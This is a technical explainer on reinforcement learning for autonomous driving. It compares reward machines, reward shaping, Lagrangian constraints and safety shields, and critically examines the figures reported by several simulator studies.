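The difference in immediate reward between waiting and running the stop sign falls from 10 to 2.71 with the negative sign and rises to 17.29 with the positive sign. A fully trained agent drives the same way in all three cases, but a partly trained agent may not. Neither paper measured violations.

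Whether this shaping speeds up learning depends on the environment. Camacho and colleagues ran each method 30 times in each of three domains, and shaping clearly improved QRM in the office grid and the Minecraft-like grid but not in the box of bouncing balls. Toro Icarte and colleagues later tested it with three learning methods:

| Domain | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two grids (tables) | Better with shaping | Better with shaping | No better, and worse in the office grid |
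| Bouncing balls, ten tasks (neural networks) | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Shaping hurt HRM, though it helped slightly for certain combinations of bonus and starting values. The researchers could not explain why it hurt. They did not use shaping for the cheetah-like robot's tasks because it works only for simple reward machines.

Starting values may explain part of this pattern. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the agent's initial Q-values. Toro Icarte and colleagues set every initial Q-value to 2 in the grids, so for the coffee task, Φ = −*v* is equivalent to starting at 1.1 before the coffee and 1.0 after it. The true values cannot exceed 0.9 and 1, so the shaped agent has much less overestimation to correct. Neural networks usually start with outputs near zero, where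 the same shaping is equivalent to starting at about −0.9 and −1, which is too low. None of these papers tested this explanation, but a small experiment with both signs of Φ and several starting values could.

Müller and Kudenko varied the starting Q-values in an ordinary 25-by-25 grid, using the optimal values as potentials. An agent whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but with starting values of 1 or −1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps. To correct this, they add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state to match the starting values. However, the potential of terminal states has to stay at zero, so the constant can attract the agent to all terminal states or repel it from all of them, good or bad.

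Another limitation is that the computed potentials depend only on the machine state. The coffee counts as one step away even if it is at the other end of the building, and until the agent finds it, every step that leaves the machine state unchanged earns the same 0.09, whichever way the agent walks. A designer who knows the map can add a potential based on distance, but then the shaping is no longer automatic.

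### Shaping errors in driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They judged that 13 contained shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and that another two arguably did. These rewards are heuristics for driving well, and each can backfire. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

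Knox and colleagues studied ten of the publications in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. Eight used reward shaping, but none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policy. Only one discussed side effects. Its simulated racing cars took poor lines through bends because the reward kept them near the centre of the track.

The study also compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed the higher return. Knox and colleagues then calculated the crash rate below which each of the nine gives driving a higher return than staying parked. Even the lowest of these rates was 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old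 drivers in the United States.

These calculations ignore discounting, which nearly all the projects used in training, so they do not exactly match what the agents were optimizing. One of the nine reward functions was written for a racing game. A designer may also choose a small collision penalty deliberately, because an untrained agent that faces a large one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

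Their paper offers eight checks for a reward function. A failure on any of the first four means that something is wrong, and a failure on the others is a warning. Applied to the stop-sign machine (in its original form, and without discounting, as Knox and colleagues do it), they give the following results:

| Check | Result for the stop-sign machine |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Passes. Stopping earns nothing in itself. |
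| Preferences that people would reject | Fails. A crash after a lawful crossing earns 0, the same as staying parked. |
| Too much tolerance of risk | Fails. Driving beats staying parked if the car obeys the sign in more than half of its trips. |
| Loopholes | Fails until the designer adds the edge for cars that back away. |
| Missing attributes | Fails. Collisions, gaps in traffic and comfort are all absent. |
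| Redundant attributes | Passes. Each reward is for a different outcome. |
| Tuning the reward until the agent behaves | Depends on how the designer works. |
| Incomplete description | Passes only if the designer also publishes the labelling function, discount factor and step length. |

The failure on risk comes from the sizes of the two rewards. With +10 for arriving and −10 for a violation, a car that runs the sign in 49% of its trips still averages slightly more reward than a parked car. The penalty would have to be 990 to make driving worthwhile only for a car that obeys the sign in at least 99% of its trips.

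A reward machine is easier to check for loops than an ordinary reward function. Abouelazm and colleagues consider driving too complex to search for loopholes by hand. In a simple reward machine, however, a program can list every cycle of machine states and add up the rewards along it. A positive total means the agent might circle there. This search would catch the +1 for stopping at the line, because the edge back to "not yet stopped" carries no penalty. It would also flag the bus route between A and B, where the cycle is intended, and it would miss any loophole in the labelling function.

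Abouelazm and colleagues propose using reward machines for another purpose, which is to switch between rewards for different driving contexts, such as motorways and junctions. They warn that designers could over-engineer such a machine by splitting driving into too many contexts. None of the driving projects they reviewed adapted its reward to the context.

### Is a reward machine only shaping plus a memory flag?

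Before reward machines, engineers stored a flag for each completed stage and gave a bonus when the flag changed. A programmer who adds the right flags to the state can reproduce the rewards of any reward machine, and an agent that learns from them will have the same optimal policies. The objection that reward machines add little to this earlier practice is therefore largely correct.

The combination of flags and shaping is also older than reward machines. One of the experiments by Ng and colleagues, as Klassen describes it, used a grid in which an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The state already recorded how many flags it had collected. Their potential for a state with *n* flags was

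$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where *t* is an estimate of the number of steps from the start straight to the goal. It rises from −0.9*t* with no flags to −0.1*t* with all four. Potentials computed from a reward machine serve the same purpose, except that a program works them out.

Potential-based shaping cannot make a car obey a stop sign if the original reward ignores stopping. Suppose the car gets +10 at its destination whether or not it stopped, and its state includes the flag "has stopped". Rolling through is optimal because the car arrives sooner. Shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), to every drive, so rolling through remains optimal whatever the potentials. Only a reward that changes the optimal policy can make the car stop, and such a reward defines the task.

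Knox and colleagues follow the standard textbooks' advice to reward outcomes rather than ways of achieving them. This advice helps to sort a machine's stages into those that belong to the task and those that are hints. The designer can ask whether it would be acceptable for the car to reach the outcome without the stage. A car that crosses safely without stopping has still broken the law, so the stop belongs in the task. If a car could somehow reach the off-ramp without first entering the adjacent lane, that would be acceptable, so the +2 for the lane change is a hint and the designer should replace it with a potential.

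CRM, value iteration and the search for profitable loops all need a reward machine's explicit transition table, which a hand-made flag buried in code does not provide. An engineer who wrote down when the flag changes and what reward follows in each case would have built a reward machine.

If an agent with a reward machine beats one whose reward and observations have no memory, the flag alone might explain the difference. To show that the machine's structure helps, researchers have to give the other agent the same flags and rewards, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did with their cross-product baseline.

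## Rewards, constraints and shields

The stop-sign machine subtracts 10 from a car's reward for crossing without stopping, but it cannot prevent the crossing. Designers have three main ways to enforce such a rule. They can penalize violations in the reward, limit the expected number of violations, or add a shield, which checks each action before the car takes it. In the table, J<sub>r</sub>(π) is the expected return of policy π without any penalties, and J<sub>c</sub>(π) is its expected number of violations.

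| Mechanism | Problem to solve | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty *p* | Maximise J<sub>r</sub>(π) − *p* J<sub>c</sub>(π) | No limit | Wherever the gain exceeds the expected penalty |
| Constraint | Maximise J<sub>r</sub>(π) subject to J<sub>c</sub>(π) ≤ *d* | Usually no limit | At most *d* on average, if training succeeds |
| Shield | Maximise J<sub>r</sub>(π) using only actions from a safe set | None, if the model is right | None, if the model is right and the shield stays on |

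A reward machine with a terminal "violation" state belongs in the first row. Ending the episode increases the penalty because the agent also loses the rewards it would have received later.

### Before learning has converged

An agent receives a penalty only after it breaks a rule. Before training, it has no reason to prefer braking to accelerating at the line. With ordinary Q-learning, it learns about the −10 penalty only by incurring it, though CRM also lets it learn the penalty from a lawful crossing. Even an agent with perfect value estimates breaks rules while it explores. If it picks one of three actions at random in 10% of its steps, it will accelerate by chance about once in 30 steps, wherever it is.

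*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this on a slippery grid, where the agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for sliding into lava. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In the motorway study by Yan and colleagues, an agent protected only by a collision penalty completed no two-lane training episode without a collision. A reward machine alone would not have prevented this, because it only gives the agent a reward.

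### A finite penalty is a price

The effect of a penalty on an optimal policy depends on how random the environment is. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that in a deterministic environment, any large enough finite penalty makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable. The smallest penalty that works is often impossible to compute.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) finds a sufficient penalty by comparing extremes. Suppose rewards lie between r<sub>min</sub> and r<sub>max</sub>, and an unsafe action leads to failure within *H* steps. At best, the agent then collects r<sub>max</sub> for *H* steps, followed by −*C* at every step forever. A safe policy collects at least r<sub>min</sub> forever. The safe policy is therefore always better if

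$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and *H* = 20, *C* has to exceed 0.22 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 22.

When an action leads to a violation only some of the time, the agent weighs the expected penalty against the gain. For merging onto a motorway, Yan and colleagues set the reward at −320 for a collision. At any other step, the reward is 0.7 times the output of their reward machine, plus 0.3 if the car has merged, for a maximum of about 1. An episode has up to 320 steps of an eighth of a second, so without discounting, the collision penalty is about as large as the maximum total reward for 40 seconds of driving.

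Suppose the car can merge into a tight gap now, with a 0.1% risk of an immediate collision, or wait for a wider gap with no risk. The expected penalty for merging now is 0.001 × 320 = 0.32. After a collision, the car also loses the reward from the rest of the episode, which is worth up to 96 with the study's discount factor of 0.99, so the risk lowers the expected return by up to about 0.42 in total. If the car waits and can keep up its desired speed on the ramp, it loses 0.3 per step, the reward for having merged. If it has to stand still, it loses up to 1 per step.

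| Collision risk | Expected cost | Shortest wait that makes the tight gap better, at full speed | The same, standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.42 | 0.25 s | 0.125 s |
| 1% | 4.2 | 1.9 s | 0.6 s |
| 10% | 42 | None | 6.75 s |

A policy that is optimal for this reward would thus accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash to save a quarter of a second. The calculation leaves out one deterrent, which is that the reward machine's output falls to zero whenever the car is too close to another vehicle. If the tight gap meant one second of unsafe distance, the car would lose another 5.4, and the quarter of a second would become 2.75 seconds. The small reward for keeping a distance then does far more to discourage the manoeuvre than the −320 does. (Yan and colleagues do not rely on the reward alone, since their system also checks each action.)

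On the icy road described earlier, any penalty above 68 would have made the careful plan better than the hasty one. But according to *ROSARL* (2023), too large a penalty can slow learning. The paper looks for the smallest penalty that minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. That probability may still not be zero, because on some roads every policy carries a risk. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds a similar limit for agents that get extra reward for keeping their actions varied. A large enough penalty can make their unsafe actions as rare as the designer likes, but cannot rule them out.

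### Limits on the average

A designer who cannot name a fair price for a violation may still know how many violations are too many. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost function and a limit *d* to an ordinary MDP, and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is at most *d*. Lagrangian methods solve it by turning the constraint back into a price, λ, which the algorithm sets:

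$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \big[\,J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

The agent learns as usual from its reward minus λ times the cost. From time to time, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and moves the price by a step of size η:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

On the icy road, the careful plan has a return of 2.82 and never runs the sign. The hasty plan has a return of 5.05 before any penalty and runs the sign in 5% of trips. Suppose the limit is one violation per 100 trips. If λ starts at 0, the agent learns the hasty plan and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. At λ = 44.5 the two plans are equally good, since 5.05 − 0.05 × 44.5 = 2.82. The best policy within the limit uses the hasty plan in one of every five trips, for an average return of 3.27.

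This policy satisfies the constraint exactly but still runs the stop sign in 1% of its trips, which the law does not allow. The constraint also limits only the average number of violations per trip, so ten violations in one trip out of a thousand count the same as one violation in one trip out of a hundred. A limit of zero would rule out the hasty plan, but the agent would still break the rule during training until λ rose above 44.5.

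*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) considers a stricter limit that caps the total cost of each trip. The state must then include the cost so far, and the paper's proof that the cap holds uses an infinite penalty.

The penalty factor can also be fixed in advance. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) penalizes the agent only for the part of its expected cost that exceeds the limit, and shows that any factor at least as large as the correct λ gives the same solutions as the constrained problem. In the icy-road example, a factor of 44.5 would be large enough. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties such as the squared excess usually match the constrained problem exactly only as the factor goes to infinity, and large factors can make learning noisy and the agent too cautious.

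How well these methods work depends on the learner. Yan and colleagues' Lagrangian agent finished 96.9% of its two-lane test episodes without a collision, compared with 8.6% for the agent with only a penalty. On the off-ramp exit task, the Lagrangian agent's rate was only 40.0%, compared with 62.1% for the penalty-only agent.

### Blocking unsafe actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield before training begins:

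1. The designer writes the rule as a *safety automaton*, a finite-state machine in which some states mean that the agent has broken the rule.
2. The designer adds an *abstraction*, a simplified finite-state model of what the environment may do after each action. It has no probabilities, but it has to include everything that can really happen.
3. An algorithm treats the two together as a game, in which the environment chooses what the agent observes and the agent chooses an action. It discards every state in which the rule is broken, then every state from which the environment can force the agent into a discarded one, and repeats this until nothing changes.
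4. At each step, the shield allows the actions that are certain to keep the game in one of the remaining states.

Suppose a car is 20 m from the stop line at 10 m/s, has not yet stopped, and can brake at 4 m/s². If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second, it will be 14.75 m from the line at 11 m/s and will need 15.1 m to stop, so the shield blocks "accelerate". If it coasts instead, it will have 15 m left and need 12.5 m, so the shield allows "coast". The reward machine would output 0 for either action and react only when the car crossed the line.

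Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to 2 litres can flow in per second, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, it works from the first training step. It also has to stay on after training. If the shield replaces "accelerate" with "brake" and the learner credits the result to "accelerate", it will go on choosing "accelerate". Penalising the rejected choice helps, but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action.

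In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing when training ended. The simulation was very simple. The car moved three pixels per step and had only walls to avoid. The 2025 thesis *Towards Responsible AI* presents its work as the first use of shielding for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators.

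### When the model is wrong or nothing is safe

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that at least one safe action will always remain if the model is right and the car starts from one of the game's safe states. This guarantee no longer holds if the road is icier than the model allows. With braking of only 2 m/s², the car that coasted to within 15 m of the line needs 25 m to stop, so it will slide across the line no matter what it does next.

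When the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, their construction counts the game as won, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. From then on, the shield allows every action. This makes sense mathematically, but it would be dangerous on a real road, where the shield could lift all restrictions just when the brakes turn out to be weaker than expected. An engineer would have to add a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible.

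A more cautious model can be too restrictive. If it assumes that any neighbouring car could swerve at any moment, the only safe action may be to stay parked.

Yan and colleagues' action check looks up the current safe distances in a table of 16 cases rather than solving a game. In three of them, the car is too close to the vehicles in front and behind and cannot safely change lanes, so the table permits only "keep the present speed". The table marks this action as safe, although it rejects it in other cases where the car is too close to the vehicle in front. The action is better understood as a default for when nothing is safe. In multi-lane tests where other vehicles forced their way into the car's lane, the complete system still had a collision rate of 13.4%.

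### One automaton, four uses

The stop-sign machine's states and transitions can serve all these mechanisms, and also a run-time monitor, which watches the car and reports violations. The uses differ in what happens around the edge to "violation":

| Use | Output | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | −10 when the car breaks the rule | A learner that finds a good policy |
| Cost signal | 1 when the car breaks the rule | A limit, and a learner that respects it |
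| Run-time monitor | An alarm or a log entry when the car breaks the rule | Somebody or something to respond |
| Shield | A list of safe actions before every step | A model of the car and the road |

A shield can enforce only part of the reward machine. It can enforce a rule if every violation happens at a definite moment, such as when the car crosses the line. It cannot enforce "eventually reach the destination", because a car that has not arrived yet may still do so. A parked car therefore satisfies the shield, and the +10 reward is its only incentive to move.

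*MOVEMO*, by Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, combines the monitor with the reward. The designer writes the reward function as a network of state machines, and a program called a model checker tests whether it has properties such as "the reward is always negative when this variable is above 20". Another tool then turns the network into a monitor that runs alongside the agent in a racing simulator and issues the rewards. Model checking can catch a badly written reward before training starts, but it doesn't verify how the trained car will drive.

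*Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Driving Policy Design for Autonomous Vehicles on Highways* (2023) instead puts a finite-state machine in a layer below the learner, where it sets the conditions for safe transitions.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a single automaton to monitor the rule, generate the cost signal and shield the agent. The agent has one policy that learns the task from the reward and a backup policy that learns to minimize the probability of a violation. The backup gets a cost of 1 when the automaton reaches a violation. Before each step, the system estimates the probability of ever breaking the rule if the agent takes its chosen action and the backup acts from then on. If this probability exceeds the risk allowed for the step, the backup takes over immediately.

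The per-step risk allowances add up to the risk allowed for the whole episode. If the total is 1% and an episode has 320 steps, an equal split allows about 0.003% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli note that equal splits are usually too cautious, so they also describe a method that carries unused risk forward.

The estimate can come from an exact model of the environment, from a model that the agent learns, or from experience without any model. The differences are large in a small version of Pac-Man, where at least 99% of episodes had to be free of violations:

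| Learner | Episodes without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 39.6% | 0.989 |
| Shield without a model | 89.4% | 0.912 |
| Shield with a learned model | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Shield with an exact model | 99.7% | 0.995 |

These figures are from the last 100 episodes of training, averaged over ten runs. Only the exact model met the requirement. With the learned model, the agent came close mainly because it stopped pursuing the task. The version without a model missed the requirement in four of nine tasks, three of them by about one percentage point. That version's guarantee holds only once its estimates have converged, so it lacks the main advantage of a classical shield.

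In a bridge-crossing task, three of the constrained methods earned no reward, while the shield without a model earned 0.998 and kept 99.8% of episodes free of violations. Q-learning with a fixed penalty did just as well. In a test with neural networks and a simulated car with two driven wheels, an agent without protection had a return of 17.4 and a violation rate of 0.084. A Lagrangian method had a return of 11.2 and a violation rate of 0.044, and the shield had 7.6 and 0.004. The shield prevented about 95% of the violations, but the agent lost more than half of its return.

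### Choosing a mechanism for each rule

Suppose a lorry has broken down in the car's lane, and the road has a solid centre line. A shield for "never cross a solid line" would keep the car behind the lorry until somebody towed the lorry away. A penalty would let the car drive around it and lose 10 points of reward. The designer can write the exception into the automaton, as in the reward machine for obstacles, but has to think of it in advance. A penalty also works for exceptions that nobody foresaw, as long as the reward includes whatever makes the exception worthwhile.

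The same flexibility lets a car cross the line to overtake a slow tractor if the time saved is worth more than 10. The designer has to build into the reward any distinction between crossing for a good reason and crossing only because it earns more reward.

Rewards also work better than shields when rules conflict. If a child runs into the road and the car can avoid her only by crossing the solid line, two shields that each enforce one rule may leave no permitted action. An agent with penalties always has a best action, and with sensible penalties it will cross the line. A designer who prefers shields has to rank the rules, as a rulebook does, so that the agent can break the less important one.

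A hard limit is useful because learning can fail. Training may stop too early, the network may estimate the value of a rare situation badly, or the designer may set the penalty too low. A shield with a correct model blocks the violation in all of these cases. For a car that learns on a real road, a shield is also the only one of the three mechanisms that can prevent the first collision, unless a simulator or recorded data supplies the violations from which the car must learn under the other two.

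A single car can use rewards, constraints and shields together. A shield is a good way to prevent collisions and stop-sign violations, because even one is unacceptable and the physics of braking is well understood. Reaching the destination has to stay in the reward. A constraint on the average suits behavior like hard braking, which is harmless now and then but a sign of bad driving if it happens at every junction.

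## Experiments in driving

Researchers have tested reward machines for driving in simulators, on tasks ranging from a few residential streets to a motorway with dozens of cars. Some studies count collisions and others count broken traffic rules. The two measures can give different results, because a car can run stop signs on an empty road without hitting anything.

### Learning the rules of a junction

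Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, had a simulated car work out a reward machine from the rewards it received. The car has to drive from A to B through a small residential area in which some roads are priority roads and the rest are ordinary. On an ordinary road, it must stop for exactly one time step at every intersection. On a priority road, it must not stop at intersections at all. It gets a reward of 1 if it reaches B without breaking either rule, and 0 otherwise. The designers' own machine for this task has four states:

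| Machine state | What the car does at the intersection | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|
| Priority road | stops | Violation |
| Priority road | drives on into an ordinary road | Ordinary road, not yet stopped |
| Ordinary road, not yet stopped | stops | Ordinary road, stopped |
| Ordinary road, not yet stopped | drives on | Violation |
| Ordinary road, stopped | stops again | Violation |
| Ordinary road, stopped | drives on into a priority road | Priority road |
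| Ordinary road, stopped | drives on into an ordinary road | Ordinary road, not yet stopped |

Part of this memory is redundant, because the car's position already shows which type of road it is on. The machine is needed to track whether the car has already stopped at this intersection and whether it broke a rule earlier in the drive, since the position shows neither.

The car does not receive this machine. It learns one with an algorithm called JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies), which repeats the following loop:

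1. The agent drives for an episode of up to 100 steps and learns by QRM, with its current guess at the reward machine as its memory.
2. The algorithm compares the rewards that the car actually received with the rewards that the guessed machine gives for the same labels. If they differ, it stores the episode's labels and rewards as a *counterexample*.
3. After every 100 episodes, if there are new counterexamples, it builds a new machine that gives the right rewards for all the stored episodes, and tries to keep the number of states small.
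4. If a state of the new machine is equivalent to a state of the old one, the agent keeps the Q-function it has learned for that state.

Suppose the first guess is a machine with a single state that always outputs 0. When the car first reaches B lawfully, it receives a reward of 1, which contradicts the guess. The smallest machine that fits this episode also has one state and outputs 1 for any arrival at B. The car then drives through an intersection without stopping, reaches B and receives 0. If the labels on arrival are the same, no one-state machine fits both episodes, so the next guess must record something about the earlier part of the drive. Because the car learns the stopping rule partly by breaking it, this training is acceptable only in a simulator.

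Finding the smallest machine that fits a set of episodes is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly in every case. Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if it always finds the smallest machine and the episodes are long enough. For *n* environment states and a true machine with *k* states, "long enough" means at least

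$$2^{\,n+1}(k+1) - 1$$

steps. With only 20 environment states and 4 machine states, this is about 10.5 million steps per episode. The experiments used 100 steps, along with a faster method that merges machine states for as long as the result still fits the data. The theorem does not cover that method, as the paper acknowledges. The condition on length is sufficient but not necessary, so JIRP may converge with much shorter episodes, and in the experiments it did.

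In the driving task, JIRP reached optimal policies within 100,000 training steps (averaged over ten runs). Two other methods still earned almost no reward after two million steps. Xu and colleagues claim in a conference poster that JIRP needs at least 20 times less experience, which matches the ratio of two million steps to 100,000.

This ratio is less impressive than it looks because both baselines were weak. One was Q-learning with a flag for each proposition that records whether the proposition has ever been true. The flag for "stopped at an intersection" never switches off, so it is useless after the first stop. The other was a hierarchical method that picks which proposition to make true next. Neither had the memory that the task requires. Ordinary Q-learning with the designers' four machine states would have been a stronger baseline, and would have shown how much extra experience the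 car needs to find the machine for itself. The experiment does show that a car can use only labels and a reward at the end to discover which part of its history matters.

In a typical run, the car learned a machine that looked different from the designers' machine but gave the same rewards for every sequence of labels that can occur on that map. Another town may allow other sequences, for which the two machines could give different rewards. The task also had no cross traffic to which the car could yield, although yielding is the reason for having priority rules. Its only propositions are "stopped at an intersection", "now on a priority road" and "at B".

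### From side streets to the motorway

Yan and colleagues describe a 2023 conference paper by Zhihao Cui and three others as the first, to their knowledge, to use a reward machine in a decision-making system for expressways. Three of those four also worked on the 2026 study. The earlier system combined a reward machine, safe-distance rules and a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. The 2026 system keeps these parts, but also checks every action and uses *mappings* to extend a two-lane design to more lanes and to ramps.

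Their experiments ran in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car chooses between going faster, going slower, keeping its speed and changing lanes, and CARLA's own controller turns the choice into steering, throttle and braking. The networks trained for 500,000 steps in traffic of medium density. Yan and colleagues then tested the car on a two-lane road at six traffic densities, on a three-lane road, and on entry and exit ramps.

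The task is easier than motorway driving in two ways. The simulator gives the car the exact position and speed of the vehicles around it, so there are no detection errors. The car's top speed is also low, at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the surrounding vehicles start at 5 to 6 m/s.

### The safe-distance rule

The reward and the action check both depend on whether the car keeps a safe distance. For the vehicle in front, the rule asks whether the car could still avoid a collision if that vehicle suddenly braked as hard as possible. The car first covers some ground during its reaction time δ and then brakes. If the car has speed *v* and maximum braking *b*, and the vehicle in front has speed *v*<sub>f</sub> and maximum braking *b*<sub>f</sub>, the smallest safe gap is

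$$d = v\,\delta + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

(A second formula covers the case in which the car brakes harder than the vehicle in front and the two come closest while both are still moving.)

Take a car at 10 m/s behind a vehicle at 6 m/s. The study sets the car's maximum braking at 6 m/s², and we assume the same for the vehicle in front. The paper uses one symbol for the reaction time and for the simulator's time step, and the only value it gives is 0.125 seconds. The car then travels 1.25 m before it brakes and 8.33 m while braking, and the vehicle in front travels 3 m before it stops:

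$$d = 1.25 + 8.33 - 3.00 = 6.58\ \text{m}$$

With a reaction time of one second, which is more realistic for a person, the gap would have to be 15.33 m. A computer can react faster, but the formula also assumes that the car brakes at its full 6 m/s², whereas the agent's "slower" action only lowers the target speed by a fixed amount.

None of the distance equations contains the length of a car, so the 6.58 m must be the space between the two bumpers. Elsewhere in the paper, the same position variable stands for the centre of a car, and the cars are 5 m long. If the program measured from centre to centre without subtracting the car length, a "safe" distance of 6.58 m would leave only 1.58 m between the bumpers. The paper does not say whether the program subtracted it.

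The low speed limit matters because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 10 m/s, the car needs 9.58 m to stop for a stationary obstacle, well within its detection range of 50 m. At 30 m/s, a normal motorway speed, it would need 78.75 m, so it could not stop in time for an obstacle first detected at 50 m. The results at 10 m/s therefore can't show how well the system would work at motorway speed.

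### The reward and the action gate

The four-state machine described earlier sets the reward to the car's speed divided by a desired speed when the relevant distances are safe, and to zero otherwise.

The desired speed, like the machine state, depends only on the present situation. It is normally the top speed of 10 m/s, but it becomes the speed of the vehicle in front if that vehicle is within a set distance and any of the four safe distances is violated. Suppose the car keeps its lane at 10 m/s with a safe gap to a vehicle ahead at 5 m/s, while another vehicle follows too closely behind. Under the printed equations, the desired speed is then 5 m/s and the reward is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 per step, twice what the car would earn at the same speed on an empty road. The agent therefore has a reason to close in on the slow vehicle until the gap in front stops being safe. Limiting the ratio to 1 would remove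 this incentive. The equations include no such limit, though the program may well apply one.

The action check, or gate, works with 11 separately trained Q-networks:

1. A network that can choose any of the four actions makes a proposal. If the table of safe actions permits it, the car carries it out.
2. If not, the gate turns to a network that has the other three actions to choose from. There are four such networks, one for each action that might be missing.
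3. If the table rejects that proposal too, the gate uses one of six networks that choose between the two remaining actions.
4. If that fails as well, only one action is left, and the car takes it.

Suppose the car is too close to the vehicle in front but all its other distances are safe. The table then permits only "slower" and "change lanes". If the first network proposes "faster" and the second "keep speed", the gate rejects both, and the third network chooses between the two permitted actions.

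The gate checks current distances but not the distances that an action will produce. A car at 9 m/s behind a vehicle at 6 m/s needs a gap of 4.88 m under the rule. If the gap is 5 m and the other distances are safe, the table permits "faster". One step at the car's maximum acceleration of 3.5 m/s² brings it to 9.44 m/s. If the vehicle in front brakes hard at the start of that step and the car brakes hard at the end of it, the car needs a starting gap of 5.57 m to avoid a collision. With only 5 m, it hits the vehicle in front even though the gate permitted every action.

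### What the collision rates show

Yan and colleagues compared their system with several others. The *ranked check* also rejects unsafe actions, but it uses a single network and tries that network's actions in order of estimated value. In *expert takeover*, a rule-based driver replaces the agent when it behaves unsafely. The table gives the percentage of test episodes without a collision.

| Scenario | Full system | Ranked check with mappings | Ranked check | Expert takeover | Lagrangian method | Collision penalty only |
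|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.1 | 96.9 | 8.6 |
| Merging | 100 | 100 | 100 | 48.2 | 57.1 | 97.3 |
| Exiting | 100 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 97.8 | 40.0 | 62.1 |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 92.9 | 87.5 | 38.0 | 78.1 | 37.9 | 5.0 |
| Merging, adversarial | 95.4 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 85.3 | 48.7 | 62.0 |
| Exiting, adversarial | 92.7 | 85.8 | 66.6 | 75.1 | 64.2 | 27.5 |

In ordinary two-lane traffic and on the entry ramp, both versions of the ranked check also avoided every collision, so these scenarios provide no evidence that a reward machine makes the car safer than an action check alone.

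In the adversarial scenarios, a vehicle in the next lane may force its way into the car's lane when the car comes near. The probability is 1 in 9 for aggressive drivers, 1 in 27 for cautious ones and zero for normal ones, and each vehicle does this at most once per episode. The full system has the highest rate in all three of these scenarios, 5 to 7 percentage points above the next best. Some of the remaining collisions may have been unavoidable, since a vehicle that swerves into the car's side can hit even a perfect driver. On the three-lane road, the full system had no collisions in ordinary traffic and collided in 13.4% of adversarial episodes. The study gives no figures for the other methods on that road. The paper's conclusion describes "collision-free behavior during both training and deployment", which is true only of the system's ordinary tests.

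Even the perfect scores are based on little driving. An episode lasts at most 40 seconds, so at 10 m/s the car covers at most 400 m. If a score of 100% came from 1,000 episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3% per episode at the 95% confidence level, or about one collision every 130 km.

Ten human drivers drove in the same simulator, but Yan and colleagues describe their safety as uneven across traffic densities and leave them out of the main results table, so comparison with them does not settle how good the new system is. The table also omits the 2023 reward-machine system, although the paper lists it as a baseline and plots its results on the two-lane road. Readers therefore cannot tell how much the new system improves on the 2023 one in the adversarial or ramp scenarios.

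Several figures in the table are hard to explain, because adversarial traffic should not make driving easier. The expert-takeover method avoided collisions in 48.2% of ordinary merges but in 85.3% of adversarial ones, and the Lagrangian method also did better on the exit ramp when other drivers were adversarial. One possible reason is that the same method can produce very different drivers from one training run to the next.

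The training figures are also puzzling. The full system reportedly had no collisions while it trained in adversarial two-lane traffic. Training lasted 500,000 steps, or at least 1,562 episodes of up to 320 steps each. At the trained car's collision rate of 7.1%, about 110 of these episodes would have ended in a crash, and probably more because the agent was still exploring. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the training traffic may have been gentler than the test traffic, or the figure may cover only part of the training.

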